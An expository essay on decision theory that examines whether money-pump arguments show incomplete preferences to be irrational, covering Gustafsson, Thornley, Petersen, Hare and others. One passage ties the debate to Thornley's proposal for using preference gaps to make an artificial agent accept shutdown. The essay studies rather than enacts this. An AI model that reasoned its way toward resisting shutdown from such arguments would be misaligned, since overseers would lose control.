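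The Principle of Unexploitability forbids paying the dealer. If a person strictly prefers X to X−, knows what decision problem she faces, and can keep X by refusing every offer, then she should not follow a plan that gives her X−. Few people would reject this principle. It is narrower than a ban on dominated plans because it forbids only paying for something one could have kept for free.

The precaution principle is more controversial, and Gustafsson derives it from others. For the two swaps, the derivation goes like this:

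1. If the woman made both swaps, her sequence of choices would be irrational, because she would end up with A− when she could have had A.
2. By the Principle of Rational Decomposition, if her beliefs and preferences are not irrational, an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice.
3. By Decision-Tree Separability, the rational status of her options depends only on the parts of the decision tree that she can still reach. At the second offer she can reach only B and A−, and she prefers neither, so neither choice is irrational.
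4. The irrational choice would therefore be the first swap.
5. By the Principle of Future-Choice Independence, the rational status of a choice doesn't depend on what she in fact chooses later. So the first swap is irrational even if she then keeps the album.

He supports step 4 by asking which choice she would regret. In the first swap she gave up the egg, which she prefers to A−, and in the second she gave up the album, which she doesn't.

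Step 5 departs from Gustafsson's earlier view. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), he suggested that the first swap would be irrational if she went on to make the second, but permissible if she kept the album. He now thinks it implausible that the rationality of a choice depends on later events.

The last step extends the argument to people who will never meet such a dealer, which is nearly everyone. According to the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, if a combination of preferences would force someone to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then that combination is irrational in every situation. A critic might reply that a sensible person can live with a weakness that shows up only in contrived cases. But other money-pump arguments need the same principle, so rejecting it would also weaken the case against cyclic preferences.

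If a rational person can have gaps, Precaution requires her to accept the first offer and Unexploitability forbids it. Gustafsson concludes that gaps are irrational. Someone who is more confident that gaps can be rational than that all the principles are true can instead reject one of the principles.

### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley rejects the conclusion. He argues that an agent with gaps can protect itself with a policy of never choosing an option that it strictly disprefers to one it previously turned down.

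In the two swaps, the policy allows the woman to trade the egg for the album. If she does, she has turned down A, so she may not take A− and she keeps the album. She ends up with A or B, never A−. When the dealer makes his four offers, she refuses to pay him. She may take the album at the third offer. If she refuses it, she has turned down B, so the policy rules out B− at the fourth offer and she keeps the egg. In the variant with two menus, picking the menu of A− and B commits her to B, and picking the other menu commits her to A.

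Thornley claims that the policy never requires an agent to change its preferences or act against them. The claim depends on three assumptions: the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers it will get, and it can work out where each choice would lead. For a finite series of offers with no chance events, the proof from these assumptions is as follows.

1. List all the final results that the agent can reach from the start. Transitive strict preferences contain no cycles, so at least one result on the list is maximal. Call it M.
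2. Since the agent knows the offers and can trace their consequences, it can find a path to M and follow it.
3. Everything it turns down on the way was on the original list, and it strictly prefers nothing on that list to M. The policy therefore never forbids it to continue towards M.
4. Everything still available was on the list too, so the agent never has to pass up something it prefers to M.

Each assumption is needed. If preferences are cyclic, there may be no maximal result to aim for. Without foreknowledge, the woman might trade the egg for the album and then learn that the dealer wants the album back, and that she can have only the egg minus one dollar or the egg minus two dollars. The policy forbids both options. A woman who strictly preferred the album to the egg could end up in the same position, so gaps are not the cause.

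The policy sometimes works even against surprise offers. In the earlier example, a woman buys a ticket on E for 0.6, and then someone unexpectedly offers her a ticket on not-E at the same price. The policy requires her to refuse the second ticket, because she strictly prefers having no tickets to holding both, and she turned down having none when she bought the first. She has no preference between holding one ticket and holding both, so refusing doesn't go against her preferences.

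The policy considers only what the agent has already turned down, so it doesn't rule out every dominated plan. Suppose the woman's relative tosses a fair coin to decide whether the egg comes with a dollar, and she plans to take the album if it does and the plain egg if it doesn't. This plan is dominated by the reverse plan of taking the egg with the dollar if it is offered and the album otherwise. The policy still permits the dominated plan, because she makes only one choice, after the toss, and has turned nothing down before it. To avoid that plan, she has to choose a whole plan before the coin lands and then carry it out.

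### Keeping what one has

The economist Michael Mandler and the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth have defended a simpler habit of keeping what you have unless someone offers you something you strictly prefer. If the woman follows this habit, which requires no memory or foresight, she refuses the first swap and keeps the egg. She also refuses all four of the dealer's offers.

The habit fails if the second offer is a sweetened version of what she started with. Suppose the dealer offers her the album for the egg, and will then offer the egg plus a dollar (A+) for the album. The album isn't strictly better than the egg, so she refuses the first swap and never gets A+. She keeps the egg (A) when she could have had the egg and a dollar, so the plan that leads to A is dominated by the plan that leads to A+.

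Thornley's policy alone wouldn't stop her from keeping the egg here, since she hasn't turned anything down yet. His assumptions about foresight help by letting her see that A is not maximal among A, B and A+. If she aims for a maximal result, she makes the first swap and may then choose either B or A+.

This failure would not count against her in a money-pump argument of Gustafsson's kind, because she paid nothing for the egg and only missed a gain. Gustafsson says that missing a sure gain can't be a general sign of irrationality, because some decision problems with infinitely many offers make it unavoidable. If someone can always add another dollar to her winnings by waiting one more step, but gets nothing by waiting forever, she has to stop at some point and will miss a further dollar whenever she does. The habit of keeping what one has therefore protects her from exploitation but not from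 dominance. In finite problems, where she could have secured the dollar, it is hard to see missing it as harmless.

### A rule for whole plans

Sami Petersen treated these questions formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that agents with gaps in their preferences play strictly dominated strategies. Their argument was a problem for Thornley's proposal, which relies on such gaps to make an artificial agent willing to shut down when someone presses a button. Petersen set out to show that the argument was mistaken. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can't force it into a sure loss, opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, and invulnerable if it is both.

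His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans and has two parts:

- Among the plans still available, set aside any that is strictly dispreferred to another, and any that is indifferent to a plan already set aside.
- Among those that remain, exclude any that was strictly dispreferred to another plan at an earlier stage.

The clause about indifference is redundant if preferences are transitive, because anything indifferent to a dispreferred plan is then dispreferred too. It matters because Petersen assumes only that no chain of weak preferences containing a strict one leads back to its starting point, which is weaker than transitivity. In the two swaps, when only B and A− are left, the first part of the rule permits both. The second part rules out A− because it was dispreferred to A at the start, so the agent keeps the album. The rule never requires the agent to choose against a strict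 preference, and only settles choices where either option would otherwise be permitted.

Petersen proved several results about agents whose preferences meet this condition, including that even a myopic one can't be compelled into a sure loss when there are no chance events. This is compatible with Gustafsson's forcing pump because Petersen and Gustafsson mean different things by force. The woman strictly prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, and the precaution principle, rather than any preference of hers, compels her to pay the dealer.

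A naive agent, which makes a new plan at every step, also avoids dominated plans if it uses Petersen's rule. When the decision problem includes chance events, this result requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. A version that uses backward induction does not need this condition. All the results for uncertainty assume a single probability function, so they cover gaps that come from an agent's values but not the gaps of the woman with the two tickets.

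Ordinary backward induction gives no prediction when an agent has a gap in its preferences. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed that the agent split the problem into cases, one for each option it might choose, solve each case, and compare the solutions. The dealer's four offers show how this differs from precaution. If the woman supposes that she would go on from the third offer to the fourth and keep the egg there, then refusing everything leads to A. On other suppositions she ends up with B or A−. When she compares these results, she rules out A− because she prefers A. She is left with the egg or the album, and the dealer gets no dollar.

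When preferences aren't transitive, the splitting procedure alone can lead to a dominated result, but Petersen proved that combining it with his rule prevents this.

The table compares the procedures on three problems in which a woman knows all the offers in advance. In the row for Thornley's policy, she also aims for a maximal result.

| Procedure | Album, then A− | Album, then A+ | The dealer's four offers |
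|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic choice | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ | A, B or B− |
| Naive choice by the Maximization Rule | A, B or A− | B or A+ | A, B or B− |
| Backward induction with precaution | A | B or A+ | A− |
| Keeping what one has | A | A | A |
| Thornley's policy | A or B | B or A+ | A or B |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | B or A+ | A or B |

Only the last two procedures avoid a dominated result in every column. Both let an option that is no longer available affect what the woman chooses now.

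### Whether lost options can matter

The central dispute is whether this is legitimate. By Decision-Tree Separability, the woman who holds the album and can have A− is in the same position as a woman who inherited the album and never saw the egg. If the second woman may pay the dollar without being irrational, so may the first. The first woman could have had the egg for free, but that is now a sunk cost, and Gustafsson asks why it should still matter to her.

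*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post on his argument against cyclic preferences, objects that he seems to assume agents who have forgotten their past. That isn't quite the assumption, since a person can remember the egg and still think it irrelevant to the choice between the album and A−.

Lost options do seem relevant in some familiar cases. In an example by the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she prefers to toss a coin. The coin lands heads, so Abigail wins. The mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat, although Benjamin's chance of winning is part of a branch she can no longer reach. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so giving Benjamin the treat after he has lost a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to him after he has won one.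 Once the descriptions of the outcomes include this difference, nothing outside the reachable part of the tree matters.

This is a good answer for the mother, but the woman with the album could try it too. She could say that "A− when I might have had A" is a different outcome from plain A−, and a worse one. Gustafsson doesn't allow this, because if people could distinguish outcomes however they liked, no sequence of choices would ever violate an axiom. He treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, and he thinks it irrational to care for its own sake about having been money-pumped. He concedes that this is a substantive restriction on what people may want. Without it, the argument would be much weaker, but with it, Gustafsson no longer judges the woman only by her own standards.

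### Sticking to a plan

Many critics of money pumps recommend resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan because one has adopted it, even if one would choose differently without it. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions and rejects all of them.

On the first, a person follows her plan even when she now prefers to depart from it. He thinks choosing against one's overall preference is plainly irrational. On the second, adopting a plan changes her preferences to fit it. But if she has to change her preferences to escape, that suggests there was something wrong with the old ones, so "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". On the third, adopting a plan makes her unable to depart from it, as Odysseus was when his men had tied him to the mast. But tying oneself to a mast is an additional option that the original problem doesn't include, and anyone who adds it can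 also attach a price that makes it unattractive.

A fourth version gives her a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that if this preference is strong enough to determine what she does, it belongs among her ordinary preferences from the start. The fifth version includes steadfastness in the description of the outcomes. He rejects this because the mere fact that she once adopted a plan is no reason to care about it now, and he argues the same way about being money-pumped.

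These objections are strongest against someone with cyclic preferences, because at some point she wants to abandon her plan and needs something to hold her to it. Someone with gaps in her preferences never reaches such a point if she aims for a maximal result. When she has the album and can have A− instead, she doesn't prefer A−, so she can keep the album without willpower, outside constraints or a change in her preferences.

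The sixth version, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, fits her case. She follows her plan as long as she doesn't prefer to depart from it. Gustafsson grants that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this, but he denies that rationality does. Suppose that in the case of the four offers she has planned to keep the egg. At the fourth offer she can still keep it, or take the album and pay a dollar (B−). Her only reason for ruling out B− at the start was presumably that she could have had B. She can no longer have B, so that reason no longer applies, and taking B− wouldn't be irrational.

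He may be right that it wouldn't be irrational, but the woman's defence doesn't depend on denying that. She has no preference between A and B−, so she has to choose in some other way, and if she may flip a coin, she may also choose by remembering her plan. Decision-Tree Separability limits what can make her choice irrational, but it lets her use any method to choose among the options that aren't irrational, including one that refers to the past.

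### Precaution against oneself

The remaining question is whether she may rely on this method in her earlier decisions. As Gustafsson reads him, Rabinowicz suggests that a person can reasonably expect to follow her plan whenever she has no preference against it. If the woman is certain that she will keep the album, the first of the two swaps exposes her to no risk. The precaution principle still forbids that swap, and it would also have her pay the dealer a dollar to avoid results that she is certain she won't choose.

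Gustafsson admits that this may seem puzzling, but he replies that he derives the principle without assuming anything about her beliefs, so her certainty about her later choice can't undermine the derivation. He suspects that people who find the case puzzling tacitly assume that it would be irrational for her to break her rule later, and this assumption contradicts Decision-Tree Separability.

I don't need to lock my door against a burglar if I am the only person in the house, though burglary would be just as wrong if I committed it.

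The woman might reply in this way. She can be confident about what she will do even if doing something else would not be irrational. Someone can be sure that she will order tea, for example, although coffee would be equally reasonable.

If she is right, one step of the derivation must be wrong, and the weakest is the Principle of Rational Decomposition. Elga defended a similar principle when he argued against sets of probabilities. Rabinowicz offered a counterexample to it. Suppose the woman is undecided between two complete rankings, one that puts the album first and one that puts it last, below A−. The first swap is acceptable on one ranking and the second swap on the other, but making both is bad on either. The sequence is irrational although neither choice is. Gustafsson objected that this treats her as myopic. Rabinowicz then suggested supposing that when she makes the first swap, she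 confidently but falsely believes she will keep the album.

Gustafsson's main reply is that a requirement that applies only to sequences of choices would be useless. People act at particular moments, and if none of the woman's choices is irrational when she makes it, the requirement never gives her any direction to choose differently. But she can use the requirement when she plans, to identify which combinations of choices to avoid. Her preferences permit either choice at the second offer, so she can follow the plan without giving up anything she wants. She can therefore avoid the loss whether or not it would be irrational to ignore the requirement.

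The answer matters even less if the aim is to predict behaviour. As Thornley notes, philosophers usually conclude from money pumps that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom, whereas writers on AI safety conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. The second conclusion requires that gaps make the agent lose something, not just that they violate some principle of rationality. In the case of the four offers, only agents with gaps that follow the precaution principle have to pay the dealer to leave. An agent that chooses myopically or naively may still lose a dollar by ending up with B−. A designer could prevent both losses by giving the agent Petersen's rule instead, without removing the gaps.

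## Completeness compared with transitivity and independence

An agent with incomplete preferences can refuse the dealer's offers without choosing against a strict preference. People who violate transitivity or independence often can't avoid the loss without choosing an option they strictly disprefer at that point. It is less clear whether the arguments against these violations still work if the argument for completeness fails. According to a footnote in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the argument for completeness uses none of the other axioms, the argument for transitivity uses completeness, the argument for independence uses both, and the argument for continuity uses all three. Thornley infers that without completeness, money pumps have probably established none of the others. He is right about the axioms in the full strength that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. But Gustafsson can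 rule out most violations of transitivity, and the most striking violations of independence, without assuming completeness.

### Strict cycles

Suppose a man can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three. When he can't taste a difference, he prefers less sugar. He can tell one lump from three, and he prefers three. He therefore strictly prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

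In the traditional money pump, he holds the cup with one lump. A waiter offers him three lumps for it, then two lumps for the three, and finally one lump for the two plus one cent. He prefers each new cup to the one he has, so he accepts all three trades and ends up with his first cup and a cent less. But if he knows about the offers in advance, he can reason backwards. He would accept the last trade, so accepting the second would leave him with one lump and a cent less. He likes that less than three lumps, so he stops after the first trade and pays nothing.

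Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, change the order of the offers so that foresight no longer protects him. He again holds one lump, and the waiter leaves as soon as he accepts an offer:

1. He pays a cent and keeps his cup.
2. He swaps his cup for two lumps.
3. He swaps his cup for three lumps.

He would accept the third offer, because he prefers three lumps to one. If he refused the second offer, he would therefore end up with three lumps. He prefers two lumps to three, so he would accept the second offer. If he refused the first, he would therefore end up with two lumps. He prefers one lump to two even at the cost of a cent, so he pays the cent. He could have kept his cup for free by refusing all three offers.

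An older money pump that also worked against people with foresight required the victim to trust his own rationality even after he had made an irrational choice. This pump doesn't require that, because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading. If each preference in the cycle still holds when the preferred option comes with one cent less, a longer series of offers can extract more than a million dollars.

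The argument uses only a few of his strict preferences. He may have gaps between coffee and tea, or between any of these cups and a wedding album. But the methods that protect someone with gaps don't help him. He can't aim for a maximal result, because for each of the three cups there is another he strictly prefers. If he plans to refuse every offer, he has to turn down three lumps at the end, even though he strictly prefers them to what he holds.

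Gustafsson also considers a rule of self-regulation, which forbids a first step that might lead to something one would never choose from the full menu. A man who follows it refuses to pay the cent and ends up with two lumps. He isn't exploited, but he too has acted against his preference, because he strictly prefers having one lump and paying a cent to having two lumps, and he knew he was effectively choosing between the two.

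### From cycles to transitivity

Transitivity of weak preference rules out more than strict cycles. Suppose the man cares only about taste, so he is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. He violates transitivity because he finds one lump at least as good as two, and two at least as good as three, but doesn't find one at least as good as three. The waiter's three offers don't work against him, because he no longer has a strict preference at every step.

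*Money-Pump Arguments* turns such preferences into a strict cycle by adding small charges. Three lumps cost two cents, two lumps cost one cent, and one lump is free. The man prefers three lumps at two cents to one free lump because of the taste. He prefers one free lump to two lumps at one cent, and two lumps at one cent to three at two cents, because in each case the options taste the same to him and the first is cheaper. The waiter can now exploit him as before.

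The same method, applied to longer chains, supports a principle that Gustafsson calls Strong Acyclicity, which says that if X₁ ≿ X₂, X₂ ≿ X₃ and so on up to Xₙ, then the agent doesn't strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁. The argument for this principle doesn't assume completeness. Petersen assumes the same principle in his proof that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid dominated plans.

The argument for transitivity needs completeness only in its last step. Suppose X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z. Strong Acyclicity rules out Z ≻ X, but only completeness rules out a gap between X and Z. With both ruled out, X ≿ Z follows, as transitivity requires.

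An agent who stops short of this last step can lose money if she doesn't plan. Suppose she strictly prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, she might take C. She would then pay a cent to exchange C for B and another to exchange B for A, and end up two cents poorer than if she had taken A at once. But if she knows about all the offers, she can see that A is the only maximal outcome, because C is worse than B less a cent, and both B less a cent and A less two cents are worse than A, so she takes A and makes no exchanges.

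### Exchanging gaps for indifference

The coffee argument relies on a one-cent charge breaking the man's indifference, which isn't always plausible. Someone might prefer a free trip to Boston to one that costs a dollar, yet be indifferent between each of these and a free trip to Austin. Gustafsson replies that indifference of this kind is as insensitive to sourings as a preferential gap, so the money pump for completeness works against it too. This reply makes the argument for transitivity depend on that pump in a second way, and anyone who has an answer to the pump can use it here.

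The reply works because one can redescribe gaps as intransitive indifference. Let "at least as good as" mean "not strictly dispreferred to". The woman has gaps between the album (B) and both the egg (A) and the egg less a dollar (A−). Under this definition, her preferences are complete but intransitive, as in the earlier case of the sweetened egg. Her strict preferences and the choices the Maximization Rule permits her stay the same.

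Someone who treats preferential gaps as indifference and requires indifference to be transitive has in effect assumed completeness. Suppose a woman ranks her paintings and ranks her songs, but can't compare a painting with a song. If we call her indifferent between her best painting and her best song, transitivity requires her to prefer that painting to her second-best song, which she doesn't. A money-pump argument against strict cycles gives her no reason to change her preferences, because they contain no strict cycle.

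The two descriptions are not equivalent in every respect, though. Gustafsson has another route from intransitive indifference to a strict cycle, which uses bets instead of small charges. Applied to the egg and the album, it starts with three bets on a wheel with three colours:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | A | A− | B |
| Second bet | A− | B | A |
| Third bet | B | A | A− |

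Suppose we treat the woman as indifferent between the album and each version of the egg. The first bet is then better than the second if the wheel stops at red and equally good if it stops at any other colour, so a principle of dominance requires her to prefer the first. By the same reasoning, she must prefer the second to the third and the third to the first, so her strict preferences form a cycle. If her preferences have gaps instead, the principle doesn't apply, because it requires one bet to be at least as good as the other at every colour. When the colours are equally likely, each bet gives the same chances of A, A− and B, so the unanimity rule makes her indifferent between the three bets.

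Calling a preference gap "indifference" is therefore harmless only if nobody draws conclusions from the label. If a person is indifferent between two options, one can replace the other in a bet without making the bet better or worse, but this doesn't hold for options separated by a gap.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, objects to an earlier version of the bets. The wheel's designer can't make the agent believe that every colour has a positive probability, and if the agent thinks one colour is impossible, there may be no cycle. His more serious objection is that preferences may depend on the events themselves. He imagines a climber choosing between Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso, which is the lowest of the three. In excellent form the climber would find them all equally dull, and in poor form all equally horrible. In fair form he is indifferent between peaks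 of similar height, but prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso. If the three events are his possible states of fitness, dominance gives only one of the three strict preferences between bets that a cycle needs.

Mongin argues that replacing fitness with the colours of a wheel doesn't remove the problem, because the climber is still uncertain about his fitness whichever colour comes up. This objection restricts the argument only for people whose intransitive preferences disappear once such uncertainty is resolved, since a dealer could wait until the climber knows that he is in fair form and then spin the wheel.

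### An agreement between Shah and Thornley

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed with Thornley how much of this matters in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*. Shah offered a small theorem. Suppose that for every pair of possible worlds, an agent has a sum of money it would pay to move from the first to the second. If no series of paid moves brings the agent back to where it started, its strict preferences can't be circular. Shah pointed out that this set-up already includes completeness, since the agent has a sum for every pair.

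Thornley accepted the theorem, but replied that it rules out only cycles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires transitivity of weak preference, and Thornley said, citing Gustafsson's footnote, that a money-pump argument for this needs to assume completeness. Shah answered that this doesn't affect a claim that already assumes completeness. They ended by agreeing that if an agent has complete preferences and avoids dominated strategies, it must be representable as an expected utility maximiser.

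This correctly treats completeness as a condition rather than a conclusion. However, money pumps still can't establish the whole conditional, and one difficulty is continuity. Suppose a man prefers two candy bars to one and prefers either to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death, however small, for the second bar. His preferences can be complete and transitive, but they violate continuity. Gustafsson shows that such a man will pay a fixed amount to remove an arbitrarily small risk, but calls this only "almost" a money-pump argument because the man gets something for his money.

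The other difficulty is independence. Like Wald's minimax rule, a rule that ranks options by their lowest expected utility across a set of probability distributions is complete but not Bayesian. To show that an agent who follows this rule will lose anything, one has to look at sequences of choices.

### A pump for independence

In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments*, a woman prefers $1 million for certain (X) to an even chance of $3 million (Y), because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she might get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. These last two lotteries are Y and X, each mixed with a one-in-three chance of nothing (Z). Mixing in Z reverses her preference, which violates independence.

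Suppose she owns the mixture with Y. A die will be rolled: on five or six she gets nothing, and on any other number she tosses a fair coin for $3 million. A dealer offers to leave at once if she pays him a dollar. If she refuses and the die shows four or less, he will offer her $1 million in place of the coin toss. She knows this and reasons backwards:

1. If the die shows four or less, she will accept the million, because she prefers X to Y.
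2. Refusing to pay the dollar therefore gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million.
3. She prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to that, even at the cost of a dollar, so she pays.

She could have kept her original lottery by refusing both offers, but she is a dollar poorer however the die and the coin fall. The argument uses two strict preferences, each strong enough that she would pay a small amount to act on it, and assumes neither completeness nor transitivity.

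Suppose that she prefers X to Y but has a gap between the mixtures. She still violates independence, which requires her to prefer the mixture with X, but step 3 fails. If a dollar is too little to close the gap, she has no preference between paying the dealer and going on, so she need not pay. If she compares whole plans, she can rule out paying, because she prefers her lottery to the same lottery less a dollar. She can plan to refuse the first offer and accept the million if it comes, and she will want to accept it when it does. Gustafsson appeals only to completeness to exclude this case.

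Suppose instead that she were indifferent between the mixtures. Let X− be the million less an amount small enough that she still prefers it to Y. The mixture with X− is worse than the mixture with X, so by transitivity it is also worse than the mixture with Y. She therefore prefers X− to Y but prefers the mixture with Y to the mixture with X−, and the dealer can exploit this reversal. If there is a gap between the mixtures, however, it may remain when X− replaces X, just as the gap between the egg and the album remains after the loss of a dollar.

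Money-pump arguments support a weak form of independence without assuming completeness. This form says that if a person prefers X to Y, she doesn't prefer a mixture of Y and Z to the corresponding mixture of X and Z. The stronger form says that she must prefer the mixture with X, and the argument for it assumes both completeness and transitivity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem uses the stronger form.

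### Seidenfeld's comparison

People's choices often conflict with expected utility theory, and some of these choices seem reasonable. The *Editors' Note* to a 1988 debate in *Economics and Philosophy* describes two main ways to accommodate them. One is to weaken the "ordering" axiom, which requires preferences to be complete, and the other is to give up independence.

Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, argued that it is better to give up ordering than independence. He claimed that an agent who keeps a complete order but gives up independence will be incoherent in sequences of decisions, whereas an agent who gives up the order in the way Levi proposed need not be. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Decisions Without Ordering*, similarly hold that independence is needed to prevent a kind of Dutch book in sequential decisions, and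 then examine what happens without the ordering axiom.

The earlier urn that was one third red, and otherwise black or yellow in unknown proportions, shows the difference. Someone can hold a ticket that pays $100 if a ball of the right colour is drawn:

| Winning colours | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | $0 | $66.67 |
| Red or yellow | $33.33 | $100 |
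| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 |

A cautious bettor who judges every ticket by its lowest expected value can rank all four. She prefers red to black, but prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both tickets reverses her preference, so she violates independence.

Gustafsson's pump for preferences of this type works as follows in this case. The bettor will toss a fair coin. On heads she gets the ticket on red or yellow, and on tails the ticket on black. Her overall chance of winning is exactly one half, whatever the urn contains, because a black ball wins only on tails and any other ball wins only on heads. After the toss, a dealer will offer her a swap for $2: "black or yellow" if she has "red or yellow", and red if she has black. She would accept in either case, because the lowest expected value of her ticket would rise by far more than $2. But with these swaps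 her overall chance of winning is still exactly one half, so going on will cost her $2 and gain her nothing. If the dealer offers to leave before the toss for $1, she pays him, although she could have kept the original gamble for free.

The second bettor has the same set of probabilities but follows the unanimity rule. She has gaps in her preferences where the first bettor's preferences reverse. After heads, for example, her ticket is worth between $33.33 and $100, and the swap would leave her with $64.67, so she has no preference between them. Before the toss, keeping whichever ticket she gets is worth $50 under every probability. Paying the dealer to leave is worth $49, and accepting both swaps is worth $48. She can therefore plan to keep her ticket, and after the toss she won't strictly prefer to do anything else.

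This supports Seidenfeld's contrast, but the second bettor isn't automatically safe. If she forgets her plan and decides again after the toss, she may accept the swap whichever way the coin lands. If she always resolves gaps by choosing the ticket with known odds, she will accept both swaps, as the cautious bettor does, and if she foresees this, she will also pay the dealer a dollar. But the cautious bettor's preferences require her to accept the swaps, while the second bettor's only permit it.

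Critics disagreed about what the argument relies on. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) identifies the central issue as how to model future choices between branches of a decision tree when an agent is indifferent between them, and finds the argument much more persuasive when read this way. The cautious bettor illustrates the problem. After heads, she is indifferent between her ticket and $33.33, and after tails, between her ticket and nothing. But before the toss, she values the two tickets together at $50 and a coin toss between $33.33 and nothing at only $16.67. If swapping later options that she is indifferent between doesn't change a plan's value, her values contradict each other.

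She might answer that she will keep the ticket whenever she is indifferent. That answer fails if the dealer offers slightly more, say $34 after heads and $1 after tails, because she then strictly prefers the money. The same extra money doesn't give the second bettor a strict preference, because her ticket might still be worth anything up to $100 after heads and anything up to $66.67 after tails.

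The philosopher Edward McClennen, who replied to Seidenfeld, preferred to give up independence and keep the ordering. He is best known for defending resolute choice, but a cautious bettor who resolved to keep her ticket would still strictly prefer to swap it after the toss, whereas the second bettor would not.

The economist Peter Hammond, who also replied, opposed weakening expected utility theory in either way. Someone who wants to keep both axioms can object that the second bettor lets an earlier plan affect a later choice. The same objection applies to the dealer's four offers, and it does not support the idea that gaps in preferences and violations of independence are equally harmful.

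### Five rules for choosing

The same comparison extends to other rules that depart from expected utility, including three that need a short explanation.

The minimax regret rule measures how far an option falls short of the best available payoff in each state, and selects the option whose greatest shortfall is smallest. Suppose there are three states and the payoffs are (3, 2, 0) for A, (0, 3, 2) for B and (2, 0, 3) for C. In a choice between A and B, the greatest shortfall is 2 for A and 3 for B, so the rule selects A. It also selects B over C and C over A. The waiter can exploit this strict cycle with the three offers if the agent counts only options still available. If she continues to count options she has lost, all three have a greatest shortfall of 3 and the cycle disappears, but her choice depends on parts of the decision tree she can no longer reach.

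Risk-weighted utility starts from the utility of a lottery's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the weights for probabilities of 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1 are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, and utility is proportional to money. Then $1 million for certain has a value of 1, compared with 0.9 for an even chance of $3 million. A one-in-three chance of $3 million has a value of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for a two-in-three chance of $1 million. These values match the preferences of the woman with the die.

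Majority rule can produce cycles even if every voter has a transitive ranking. In a case that *Money-Pump Arguments* takes from Condorcet, a third of the voters rank A above B above C, another third rank B above C above A, and the rest rank C above A above B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A committed democrat who adopts the majority's preferences therefore has a cycle of strict preferences. So does a person who prefers whichever option does better on two of three criteria, if the criteria rank the options in these three ways.

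All the arguments in the table assume that what an agent may rationally choose depends only on the options she can still reach. The last column assumes that she knows all the offers in advance.

| Rule | Axiom it violates | Dominance argument against it | Does the argument assume completeness? | Can she avoid the loss without choosing against a strict preference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, with any maximal option permitted | Completeness | The dealer's four offers for the egg | No, but it assumes the precaution principle | Yes |
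| Highest minimum expected utility | Independence | The coin and the tickets on the urn | No | No |
| Minimax regret, applied to the options still available | Transitivity | The waiter's three offers | No | No |
| Risk-weighted utility | Independence | The die and the offer of $1 million | No | No |
| Majority rule with a cycle | Transitivity | The waiter's three offers | No | No |

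## Dominance arguments against gaps that need no sequence of trades

A money pump requires several offers, so someone with gaps in her preferences can protect herself by planning ahead or by remembering what she turned down. Several recent arguments against gaps concern a single choice between uncertain options, where neither strategy helps. These arguments depend on how preferences between outcomes should carry over to lotteries.

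### Two opaque boxes

The philosopher Caspar Hare described the central case in *Take the Sugar* (2010). Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes will hold the Fabergé egg (A) and which the wedding album (B). He then puts a dollar in the right-hand box. The woman sees where the dollar goes but doesn't know which box holds the egg. She may take one box.

| | Egg in the right box | Album in the right box |
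|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | A+ | B+ |
| Take the left box | B | A |

Adding a dollar doesn't close her gap between the egg and the album, so whichever way the coin landed, she doesn't prefer what is in the right box to what is in the left. But the right box gives her an even chance of A+ or B+, while the left gives her only an even chance of A or B.

Hare found powerful arguments on both sides. If the agent could look inside the boxes, she would have no preference between them and could take either. She knows this in advance, so it seems she may take either without looking. But the dollar is a reason to take the right box, and she knows of no reason to take the left one.

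Hare also compared the case with a simpler game, in which a coin toss decides whether a single box holds the egg or the album, and the woman can take the box with or without an extra dollar. Here she clearly has to take the dollar. Taking the box with the dollar has the same possible results, with the same chances, as taking the right box in the original game, and taking it without the dollar matches taking the left box. If only results and their chances matter, she has to take the right box in the original game too.

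He leaned towards a theory he called prospectism, which permits an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one way of completing the agent's preferences. It resembles Levi's rule, with utility functions in place of probabilities. Every completion ranks A+ above A and B+ above B, so the right box always has the higher expected utility.

### Competitiveness

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, argue that she may take either box. They call an option competitive if, in every state, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. Under their principle of Competitiveness, an agent may choose any competitive option. Both boxes are competitive. Leaving the dollar in the game with one box is not competitive, because its result is worse in both states.

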